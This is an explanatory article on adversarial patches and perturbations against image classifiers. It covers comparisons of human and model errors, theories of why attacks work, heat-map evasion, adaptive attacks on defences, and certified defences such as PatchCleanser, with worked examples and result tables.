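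In experiments like the omelette one, the smallest alteration, 2 steps out of 255, led people to make the choice it favoured on 52% of trials. A network that had not been used to compute the alteration made that choice on 85.3%. Chance is 50%, so the alteration changed about 2 choices in 100 for people and 35 in 100 for the network. Inattentive participants pull the human figure towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

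A shift of this size is detectable only over thousands of choices, and nobody in these experiments mistook an omelette for a cat. But the shift is larger than expected if the alterations meant nothing to people, and it fits the view that attacks exploit real but fragile cues in photographs. The type of network also mattered. In a direct comparison, people preferred alterations computed on transformers to those computed on convolutional networks, possibly because the transformers' alterations followed object edges more closely.

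### Do people and models fail on the same pictures?

Researchers can also compare people and models without attacking anything, by giving both the same difficult photographs. If they have similar accuracy but fail on different pictures, they are probably using different cues. The usual measure is error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

$A$ is the share of pictures on which the person and the model are both right or both wrong, and $C$ is the share expected if their failures were unrelated. If each is right 80% of the time, $C$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If $A$ is 80%, $\kappa$ is then 0.375. $\kappa$ is 1 when the person and the model fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 when their failures are unrelated.

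Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, compared models with people on photographs with distortions such as noise and inverted colours, which the people had seen for 200 milliseconds. A large open version of CLIP scored 0.28 for agreement with people about which pictures are hard. Blurring the pictures before giving them to the model raised the score to 0.37, which the researchers say halves the remaining gap between the model's score and the score for two people. That would put two people at around 0.45, so people are far from unanimous themselves.

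Blurring alone has a surprisingly large effect. Wolff and colleagues argue that a person who sees a picture for 200 milliseconds takes in mainly coarse detail, so blurring gives the model similar information. If so, part of the measured difference between people and models may come from the short viewing time. On another set of distorted pictures, *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and various models.

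For absurd labels, it matters more whether people and models give the same wrong answer. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) also measured this in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouping the distortions by how hard people found them. On moderately distorted pictures, several models shared a person's wrong answer almost as often as another person did. On heavily distorted ones, convolutional networks shared almost no wrong answers with people. Vision-language models, such as CLIP and BLIP, were the most consistently human-like, but no model agreed with people overall as much as people agreed with each other. Only four people saw each level of distortion, and the models are older than today's chatbots.

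Newer models also make mistakes that are easier to understand. In an example from *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), a Gemini model mistook a lamp on a wall for another gun.

### Pictures that split the classifiers

Distorted photographs may miss the pictures on which people and models differ most. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for such pictures directly. They took four classifiers trained to withstand faint noise tailored to fool them, and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that two of the four labelled differently. One might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

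The majority choice among the other people matched a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers' answers matched people's choices only 49% to 51% of the time, and no more often on pictures where all ten people agreed.

The second result is not as bad as it sounds, because the average for the four classifiers had to be 50%. Each picture was one that two classifiers disagreed about, and a person could agree with only one of them. The experiment could have found one classifier that people regularly agreed with, but it didn't.

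The comparison is fairer with 17 other hardened classifiers that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. These agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. The pictures still came from a search for disagreement, so the 14-point gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary photographs.

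With chatbots, researchers can let both people and models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list of labels. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a viewer can combine scattered cues into a whole object. On the same 60 questions, people averaged about 67%, and none of three vision-language models scored above 30%. Only seven people took part, and the gap varied with the type of picture. People scored 89% on one type and the best model 18%, but on another type the best model scored 88% and people 71%.

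## Studies of why a small patch outweighs the rest of the picture

Brown and colleagues think the toaster sticker outweighed the banana because classifiers learn to report the most conspicuous item in a picture. They have to learn this because a training photograph often shows several things but has only one correct label. The sticker's pattern is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

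They present this as a belief and did not test it. One test would be to train a network with several labels per picture and check whether the sticker still worked. The idea is also hard to test without a separate measure of what is conspicuous to a network. Otherwise "conspicuous" may only mean "raises the toaster score a lot", which the sticker was designed to do. Training with one label per picture can't be the only cause, since small computed squares also change the answers of chatbots, which learn from captions and sentences.

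### An example with 49 cells

A small patch may outweigh the rest of the picture partly because of how the network averages its evidence. ResNet-50 turns a picture into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding the evidence from one region, and averages the 49 cells before it computes the logits. ReLU removes negative values but sets no upper limit, so one cell can contribute far more to the average than another.

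Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of an image's 49 cells cover a banana and each gives 20 points of evidence for "banana", which averages about 4.1 over all 49 cells. Three other cells cover a patch, and each gives 150 points for "toaster", which averages about 9.2. If these averages are the logits and there are only two labels, "toaster" leads by 5.1 and the softmax gives it about 99%, even though the evidence for "banana" has not decreased.

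A real toaster in the same three cells, at 20 points each, would average only 1.2 and lose to the banana, as the toaster photograph usually did in the control experiment. A larger patch needs fewer points in each cell. To reach 99%, a patch in a single cell would need about 425 points, while one spread over ten cells would need only 43 in each.

If the network caps every cell at 20 points, the patch's score drops to 1.2, the banana's stays at 4.1, and the network classifies the picture as a banana with about 95% confidence. Some defences cap the evidence in this way.

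Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found, in *Defending Against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, that patches made to work on any picture usually do produce very large internal values in common convolutional networks. The example is still a simplification, especially for VGG16, the network that labelled the banana photograph, because VGG16 passes its grid through further layers instead of averaging it.

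It also assumes that each cell responds only to its own part of the picture. In ResNet-50, successive layers combine information until every cell can draw on almost the whole picture, so a patch can also affect cells it doesn't cover. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) tested versions of ResNet-50, called BagNets, whose cells each draw on only a small square of the picture. With squares 33 pixels wide, the correct label was among the top five for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. With 9-pixel squares, it was still 70.0%. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet by adding up evidence from tiny regions, without using how they fit together. Small squares limit how many cells a patch can reach, but not how strongly it can affect them.

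This arithmetic explains how a patch can outweigh the rest of the picture once its pattern produces extreme evidence, but not why such patterns exist. Researchers have proposed several broader explanations, mostly from work on faint changes to whole pictures.

### Useful but fragile cues

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause lies in the photographs, which contain many faint patterns that correlate with certain labels but that people don't notice. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attacker can alter them without changing anything a person would see.

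For a task with two labels, written as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they define a cue as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. The cue is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

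A fragile cue meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training rewards only the first.

To test whether fragile cues are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels. For each photograph they picked a new label, faintly altered the photograph until an ordinary network gave it that label, and filed it under that label. The pictures would look mislabelled to a person, who might see a dog filed under "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and then tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

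The new network got 63.3% right when the researchers picked the new labels at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When the new labels followed a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat, it got 43.7% right. This second result is more impressive, because a network that had learned from the visible objects would have labelled dogs as cats and scored close to zero. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the network got 87.9% right with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

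Fragile cues would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs probably learn similar cues. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. Attacks computed on ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

One objection is that the new network might have copied the old one, which had determined every alteration. In their reply to the comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't be copying weights. It could only be copying the cues that the old network used, as they had proposed.

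A more serious objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful cues. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) computed alterations that fooled one network while ten others still gave the correct label. These alterations succeeded 98.6% of the time on the network under attack but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained one, where ordinary alterations succeeded 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the training experiment with a fixed rule for the new labels. The network trained this way got 2.5% of normal photographs right, compared with 23.7% when he used ordinary alterations. It had learned from the visible objects, and so gave them the wrong labels.

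Nakkiran also built a task that he argues has no fragile cues. The network had to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. ResNet-18 was still robust after one pass through the training pictures. Once it had trained long enough to match 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test picture, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

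Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile cues were the only cause. They also noted that the alterations that didn't transfer were the same ones that a new network learned nothing from, as their account predicts. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. Fragile cues explain many of the attacks that transfer, but networks have other weaknesses.

The usefulness of the cues depends on the training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one set of pictures with only fragile cues and another with only robust ones. They trained networks on each set with labels, and also with three methods that need no labels, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. They then compared each network's classification performance with what the same method achieved on normal photographs. On CIFAR-10, robust cues kept at least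 79% of that performance under all four methods, while fragile cues kept as little as 31% under one of them. The fragile cues came from a network trained with labels, which favours that method, but cues from networks trained without labels were equally hard to reuse elsewhere. Attacks also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

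The toaster sticker only partly fits this account. Shared cues are a plausible reason why one pattern works on several networks, but the sticker is bold and looks somewhat like a toaster, so it can't consist only of cues that people miss.

### Surface texture or small shapes

Geirhos and colleagues proposed that ImageNet networks recognise objects mainly by surface texture, while people go by shape. They gave an image of a cat the texture of elephant skin, using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. ResNet-50 labelled the result "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat.

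Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, using 16 kinds of object, and showed them to people for 300 milliseconds each. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 17.2% of VGG16's. ResNet-50's reliance on texture came more from its training than its design. When the researchers trained it on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped, the share of its answers matching the shape rose to 81%.

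This became the standard test of what a network looks at, but it has several faults. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the repainting spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence across the picture gets much more evidence for the texture. The people tested answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

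Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape, then used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt smaller shapes as well. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping edges. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each viewer kept.

| Viewer | 3 by 3 tiles shuffled | 6 by 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed |
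| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

They conclude that older networks rely more on small shapes, such as parts of an object, than on texture. But comparing the last two columns is not quite fair, because by their own measurements the smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 6 by 6 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing viewers within a column is safer, and shows that ResNet-50 with basic training depended far more than people did on small shapes and somewhat more on texture, and that better training removed much of the difference.

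Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the repainted pictures are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they identified the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. The usual score doesn't show this because it is a ratio, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that identifies 80% and 20%. On new pictures with clearer shapes and textures, the networks averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture. Researchers still use the older test, but with more care. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, interprets it as a measure of what a network prefers rather than what it strictly relies on.

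The dispute has limited bearing on the patch, because a small sticker has room for both a texture and small shapes, though not for a convincing object with its surroundings. Whether an older network relies on textures or small shapes, the sticker could supply much of what the network uses to classify an image. This is consistent with the finding that a small patch could imitate a baseball much more easily than a volcano.

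### The link to ordinary errors under noise

Another explanation is that adversarial errors follow from classifiers' ordinary mistakes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that because classifiers misclassify some pictures with random noise, there must also be misclassified pictures much closer to the original.

Think of each picture as a point, with one coordinate for each of its $n$ pixel values. If the border between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance $d$ from the picture to the nearest error is

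$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise in each pixel value, and $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share to a number of standard deviations, which is −2.33 for 1%. With noise of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a 1% error rate, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ away, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 pixel values (24 times as far as the nearest error) and about 39 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels (167 times as far).

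The gap is so large because random shifts mostly cancel out, while an attacker can direct the whole change toward the border. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already proved that, for linear classifiers, this advantage grows with the square root of the number of input values.

Real networks don't have flat borders, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicts the distances fairly well for several networks. In one example, an ImageNet network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Training with noise also made networks moderately more resistant to attacks, and training against attacks made them better at classifying noisy pictures. But both kinds of training made networks worse on pictures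 with fog or low contrast. Training against attacks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with very low contrast from 85% to 55%.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, are less hopeful about noise. They found a successful faint attack for 94.2% of the ImageNet pictures they tried on ResNet-50. They then tested each of these pictures with 2,000 samples of random noise, up to ten times as large as the attack. The noise caused at least one error for only 2.5% of the pictures.

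This is consistent with the formula. With a flat border, noise would have to be well over a hundred times as large as the attack to cause errors even 1% of the time. But it counts against using noise as a remedy or a safety test. A network can pass thousands of random trials and still make an error on a very similar image. When Sutton and colleagues trained networks with heavy noise, accuracy fell sharply and the networks remained almost as easy to attack.

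The noise explanation fits the panda misclassified as a "gibbon" better than the banana misclassified as a "toaster", because a patch is not a small change in this sense. If a patch covers 10% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture and shifts every value there by 0.3, the result is a distance of about 37 from the original, nearly as far as the noisy copy in the example above.

### Many features in few units

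A network may have to represent more features than it has units, the individual numbers that a layer computes. It can do this by encoding each feature as a combination of many units, which researchers call superposition. These combinations overlap, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes this interference as a drawback that comes with the extra capacity.

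An attacker could exploit the overlap by nudging many unrelated features at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 features each overlap with "toaster" by 0.05. Raising each feature by 1 would add 5 to the toaster score, although none of them has anything to do with toasters. Goodfellow and his co-authors made the same argument about many small contributions from pixels, and here it applies to features inside the network.

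*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses three experiments with very small networks and ResNet-18 to test whether superposition causes adversarial examples, and concludes that it is at least one cause. That caution is appropriate, because evidence from small networks may not carry over to large ones. It is also unclear how much interference reaches the output, since later steps such as ReLU may filter some of it out, and networks may even use some of it. Researchers also disagree about how mixed single neurons are. Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function.

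### Predicting errors by looking inside

Researchers who understand what a network responds to should be able to predict its mistakes. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) predicted one using *Activation Atlas*, a map of the patterns that GoogLeNet responds to. They collected the network's internal values for a million pictures, grouped similar values, and had a program draw, for each group, a picture that would produce its average values. The map also showed which labels each group supported.

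One of the groups that supported "great white shark" looked like a baseball, probably because red stitching on white resembles a shark's teeth and gums. The researchers pasted an ordinary photograph of a baseball into a picture of a grey whale, and GoogLeNet changed its answer to "great white shark". A person had worked out from the map that the baseball should work, without the computation needed to design the toaster sticker.

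A few hand-picked successes are weak evidence of how often such predictions come true, and finding them by eye is slow. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their program looks for ordinary pictures that affect the inside of the network much as a computed patch does, then tests them by pasting them into other images. It rediscovered earlier examples and found hundreds of new ones that people could easily describe. Some absurd errors therefore come from associations that a person can understand once they are pointed out.

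Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, tried to predict which models are harder to attack. They computed which pixels most affect a model's answer and checked whether these lay along the edges and other visible structure of the picture. They expected models to be harder to attack if they did. Across 38 systems, including chatbot-style models, the method put about 84% of pairs of models in the same order as actual attacks did, compared with 50% for guessing. The agreement fell substantially when they scrambled the positions of the sensitive pixels, so the method depends on where those pixels are. It ranks models by their resistance to faint changes but doesn't identify which pictures a model will get wrong, and the comparison didn't include patches.

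### Heat maps that miss the patch

Many people check a classifier's answer with a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that supposedly led to it. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, works on a grid of cells like the one in the example above. It uses gradients to estimate how much each type of signal in the grid raises the chosen label's logit. It then adds up the signals in each cell, weighted by these estimates, and sets negative totals to zero.

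Heat maps work well on ordinary patches. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, put a patch covering 8% of the picture in a corner of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on the network VGG19. The patches produced the chosen label almost every time, and on average 76% of the heat map's total fell on the patch, as one would expect if the patch were the most conspicuous thing in the picture.

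The researchers then trained new patches with a penalty that grew with the amount of heat on the patch. The new patches still produced the chosen label 78% of the time, but only 6.8% of the heat fell on them, less than if the heat had been spread evenly over the picture. On two other networks, the new patches succeeded in more than 90% of cases and received 5% to 8% of the heat.

Only the patch had changed, so it must have caused the wrong label, and Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM doesn't reliably show the cause of an answer. One possible reason is that each cell draws on a wide area of the picture, so a patch can affect the label through cells elsewhere in the grid. The modified patches also complicate Brown and colleagues' explanation that a patch works by being conspicuous. If conspicuousness is measured by heat on a Grad-CAM map, a patch can change the label without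 being conspicuous.

A more direct method covers one small part of the picture at a time and records how far the score drops. Subramanya and colleagues tried it on a network trained specifically to produce better heat maps. An ordinary patch accounted for 80% of the heat and a modified one for 32%. The modified patch was harder to spot, but its share of the heat was still about four times its share of the picture's area. The researchers had designed it to evade only Grad-CAM, so a patch designed to evade both methods might be better hidden.

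## Defences, and what can be proved about them

The patches that stayed out of Grad-CAM's heat maps did so because their makers trained them to fool that method. An attacker who knows about a defence can similarly compute a new patch against the classifier and the defence together, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Stopping the ten patches of ImageNet-Patch therefore shows only how a defence performs against attackers who don't know about it.

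### Attackers who know the defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences guarded against faint changes to the whole picture, not patches, and their inventors claimed that they withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They spoiled the gradient, so attacks that follow it failed, but slightly altered pictures that fool the classifier still existed.

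Some of the defences first cleaned the picture with a step that has no usable gradient. The cleaned picture looks almost the same as the original, so the attacker can run the cleaning step normally and then compute the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over the many steps of an attack. Other defences altered the picture at random before classifying it. Against these, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations, as in the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle. The attacks cut accuracy to 9% or less for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the seventh.

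Patch defences have failed in the same way. One defence, feature norm clipping, limits very large values inside the network. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes a test of it on a person detector, with patches up to one and a half times the usual size. At the largest size, the strongest adaptive patch did about as much damage with the defence as without it. A cap does less against a larger patch. In the example with 49 cells, a cap of 20 points stops a patch covering three cells, but a patch covering eleven would still beat the banana's ten.

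One successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defence that has survived every attack so far may be strong, or it may fail against an attack nobody has tried yet. Showing that it is secure means showing that no attack can succeed.

### Training on patched pictures

The two defences from 2018 that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, in which the training program attacks the network and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked pictures. For patches, the program looks for weights $\theta$ that achieve

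$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p,\,l}\; L\big(\theta;\, A(p,x,l),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into the photograph $x$ at position $l$, and $L$ is the loss for the correct label $y$. The inner part searches for the most damaging patch and position, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. An attack with 100 gradient steps adds about 100 passes through the network to each training step, so this method takes a lot of computation. The search may also miss the most damaging attack, so the trained network may still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

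The stronger of the two defences kept 47% accuracy on small CIFAR-10 photographs with faint changes of up to 8 brightness steps. That is far above zero, but an undefended network scores about 95% on unaltered photographs. Athalye and colleagues also note that training against one kind of change gives limited protection against others, which fits the accuracy that the three hardened networks lost in the ImageNet-Patch test.

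*IPG* (2025) describes training a classifier while a second network keeps generating new patches, but concludes that lasting protection is hard to achieve because a patch's position can vary. Some groups combine adversarial training with another defence. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tests a detector of people that has both adversarial training and a filter based on spatial frequencies. The detector's average precision, a standard measure for detectors, was at least 89.6% against patches designed to look natural. That is a good score, but the need to look natural also limits which patches an attacker can use.

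### Finding the patch and erasing it

A defence can instead look for the patch, black it out or paint over it, and classify what is left. This works well against some old patches. *IAP* tests the original Google patch design, aimed at "toaster", against six such defences. The patch succeeded less than 3% of the time against three of them, but between 33% and 47% against the other three. The faint patches introduced in *IAP* had high success rates against all six, even though they were computed against the undefended classifier.

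Results against adaptive attacks vary. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that these attacks easily bypassed SAC, which finds and removes patches, but that another defence, PAD, withstood them. DIFFender, which uses an image generator, did better than NutNet, a similar defence. The paper's explanation is that the generator's randomness makes adaptive attacks harder to train. This is only mildly reassuring, because randomness was one of the protections broken in 2018.

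Kumar and Agarwal tested how well a detector recognises patches it hasn't seen. They ran clean and patched pictures through an existing network and trained simple classifiers on its internal values to tell the two apart. When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best accuracy was 99.0% on ImageNet pictures and 99.3% on COCO, another photograph collection. When they trained on one of the ten patches and tested on the other nine, the best accuracy fell to 76.9% on ImageNet and 79.9% on COCO. If half of the test pictures were clean, as the design suggests, guessing would score 50%.

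Training on a single patch makes the test harsh, since a real defender would use many. But all ten patches came from ImageNet-Patch, and none was designed to evade the detector. A patch made in another way could resemble the training patch less. Even 77% accuracy would be too low for most uses. If one picture in 1,000 carried a patch and the detector misclassified 23% of patched pictures and 23% of clean ones, it would raise about 230 false alarms per 1,000 pictures and might still miss the patch. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the near-perfect scores can give a false sense of security.

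### PatchCleanser, step by step

A certified defence comes with a proof that, on a given picture, no patch up to a stated size can change the answer. The proof holds for any pattern and position, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced a certified defence that works with any image classifier.

PatchCleanser hides the patch without having to find it. The defender first chooses the largest patch to guard against, then prepares a set of square masks such that at least one of them completely covers any patch of that size, wherever it is. Suppose the picture is $n$ pixels wide, the patch is $p$ pixels wide, and there are $k$ mask positions in each direction. The spacing $s$ between masks and the mask width $m$ are then

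$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the main test, the picture is 224 pixels wide, the patch is 32 (2% of the area) and $k$ is 6. That gives 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide and starting at most 33 pixels from its neighbour. Some mask therefore starts no more than 32 pixels to the left of the patch and reaches at least as far as the patch's right edge. The same holds from top to bottom.

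The defence then works as follows:

1. It classifies the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that label.
2. If they don't, it notes the most common label and looks at each mask that gave a different one. It leaves that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask.
3. If all 36 of these new answers match the first mask's answer, it returns that label. Otherwise it rejects that mask's answer and moves on to the next mask that disagreed.
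4. If it rejects them all, it returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose the picture shows a banana with a toaster patch. Most masks leave the patch visible, and the classifier outputs "toaster". One mask hides the patch, and the output is "banana". In the second round, that mask stays in place, so the output remains "banana" under every second mask. PatchCleanser therefore returns "banana", although most of the first masks gave "toaster". If another mask had produced "lemon" while the patch was still visible, one of the second masks would have hidden the patch and changed the output to "banana". PatchCleanser would then have rejected "lemon" because the outputs disagreed.

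### The theorem and why it holds

The guarantee depends on how the classifier $f$ behaves on the clean picture $x$, whose correct label is $y$. Each mask $m$ in the set $\mathcal{M}$ is a grid that is now 0 where it hides the picture and 1 elsewhere. The theorem states that if

$$f(x \odot m_1 \odot m_2) = y \quad \text{for every } m_1, m_2 \in \mathcal{M}$$

then PatchCleanser returns $y$ for the clean picture and for every version of it with one patch up to the chosen size. In other words, if the classifier is right under every pair of masks, no such patch can change the answer.

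To see why, take any patch and a mask that covers it, and call this mask the good mask. The patched picture differs from the clean one only where the patch is, so under the good mask the two are identical. The condition then guarantees the correct label whenever the good mask is in place, alone or with a second mask. PatchCleanser has three ways to return an answer, and none of them can produce a wrong label:

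- **All first-round answers agree.** The good mask gave the correct label, so they all did.
- **A label passes the second round.** One of the second masks was the good mask, which gave the correct label. Since all the answers agree, they are all correct.
- **The most common label wins by default.** If that label were wrong, the good mask would have disagreed with it in the first round and gone on to the second. There it would have given the correct label under every second mask, and PatchCleanser would have returned that label before reaching this step. The most common label must therefore be correct.

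To certify a test picture, a program checks the condition directly. The order of two masks doesn't matter, and using the same mask twice is the same as using it once, so 36 masks give 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs and 36 single masks. The program certifies the picture only if the classifier is right in all 666 cases.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass certification. It is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, because a picture without a certificate may still be safe.

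### Results on ImageNet

With a vision transformer as its classifier, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the transformer alone. It certified 66.4% of the pictures against a square patch covering 1% of the area, 62.1% against a 2% patch and 59.0% against a 3% patch. The best earlier certified defence in the comparison, PatchGuard, labelled 54.6% of clean pictures correctly and certified 26.0% against a 2% patch.

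It took about 672 milliseconds per picture on average, mostly because it runs the classifier at least 36 times. A version with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds and got 82.7% of clean pictures right, but certified only 44.3%. These averages are for clean pictures, which often need only the first round. A patched picture usually causes disagreement and needs more runs, so an attacker could slow the system down even without changing its answer.

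Certification fails most often when the masks hide the parts of the picture that the classifier relies on. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), Saha, Yu and colleagues point out that no classifier can pass the test if two masks hide the whole object. But many failures are avoidable because part of the object is still visible. Xiang and colleagues had trained their classifiers with masks in random places. Saha and colleagues instead searched for the masks that caused the highest loss on each training picture and trained on those. For a 3% patch, certified accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.3%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 83.1% to 82.0%.

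Traffic signs are harder, because the digits or symbol in the middle often carry all the information. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on 43 types of German sign, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With two normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the pictures. For the first network, a single mask over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59% of the signs, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit pictures. Training the networks on pictures covered by pairs of the defence's masks, often placed near the centre, raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%.

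Saxena and colleagues also attacked the signs with computed patches. On these, PatchCleanser lowered the normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%. With the new training, the network's accuracy with PatchCleanser was 85.7%. That figure may be too high for an attacker who knows the defence, because the patches targeted the undefended network. The certified accuracy of 60.0% also holds against such attackers.

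### Limiting what each region can contribute

Several older certified defences use classifiers that, like BagNets, collect evidence from small regions of the picture. A patch can affect only the regions it touches. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calculates the maximum number of these in each direction as the patch width plus the region width minus 1, all divided by the spacing between regions and rounded up. A patch 32 pixels wide, with regions 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, can affect up to 6 regions in each direction, or 36 in total. These defences then cap or discard suspicious evidence, or give each region one vote.

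*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates voting with a picture cut into five strips. The classifier labels four strips "panda" and one "cat". Suppose a patch can touch two neighbouring strips. If it covers the "cat" strip and a neighbour, "panda" keeps at least three votes and wins. If it covers two "panda" strips, "cat" could win by three votes to two. The picture gets no certificate, because the guarantee has to hold for every patch position. Each vote that switches from "panda" to "cat" cuts the lead by two, so the correct label needs a large lead.

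Zhou and colleagues also certify a weaker result, that the correct label stays among the top few, which may be enough for an app that shows a list of matches. Suppose "panda" has nine votes, "cat" four and "dog" four, and a patch controls three of the panda votes. "Panda" could fall to six votes and either "cat" or "dog" could rise to seven, but three votes aren't enough for both to catch up, so "panda" stays in the top two. Earlier methods compared the labels one pair at a time, so they counted the same three votes twice and could only guarantee third place.

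Defences that use small regions can be fast, because many of them run the network only once. But each region shows little of the object, so the classifier makes more mistakes. *PatchCURE* combines the two approaches. Its early layers process small regions once, and it then applies PatchCleanser's double masking to their output instead of to the picture. The table shows how these defences performed on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser scores slightly lower here than in 2021 because its classifier had less training data.

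| Defence | Correct on clean pictures | Certified | Pictures per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (vision transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 192 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
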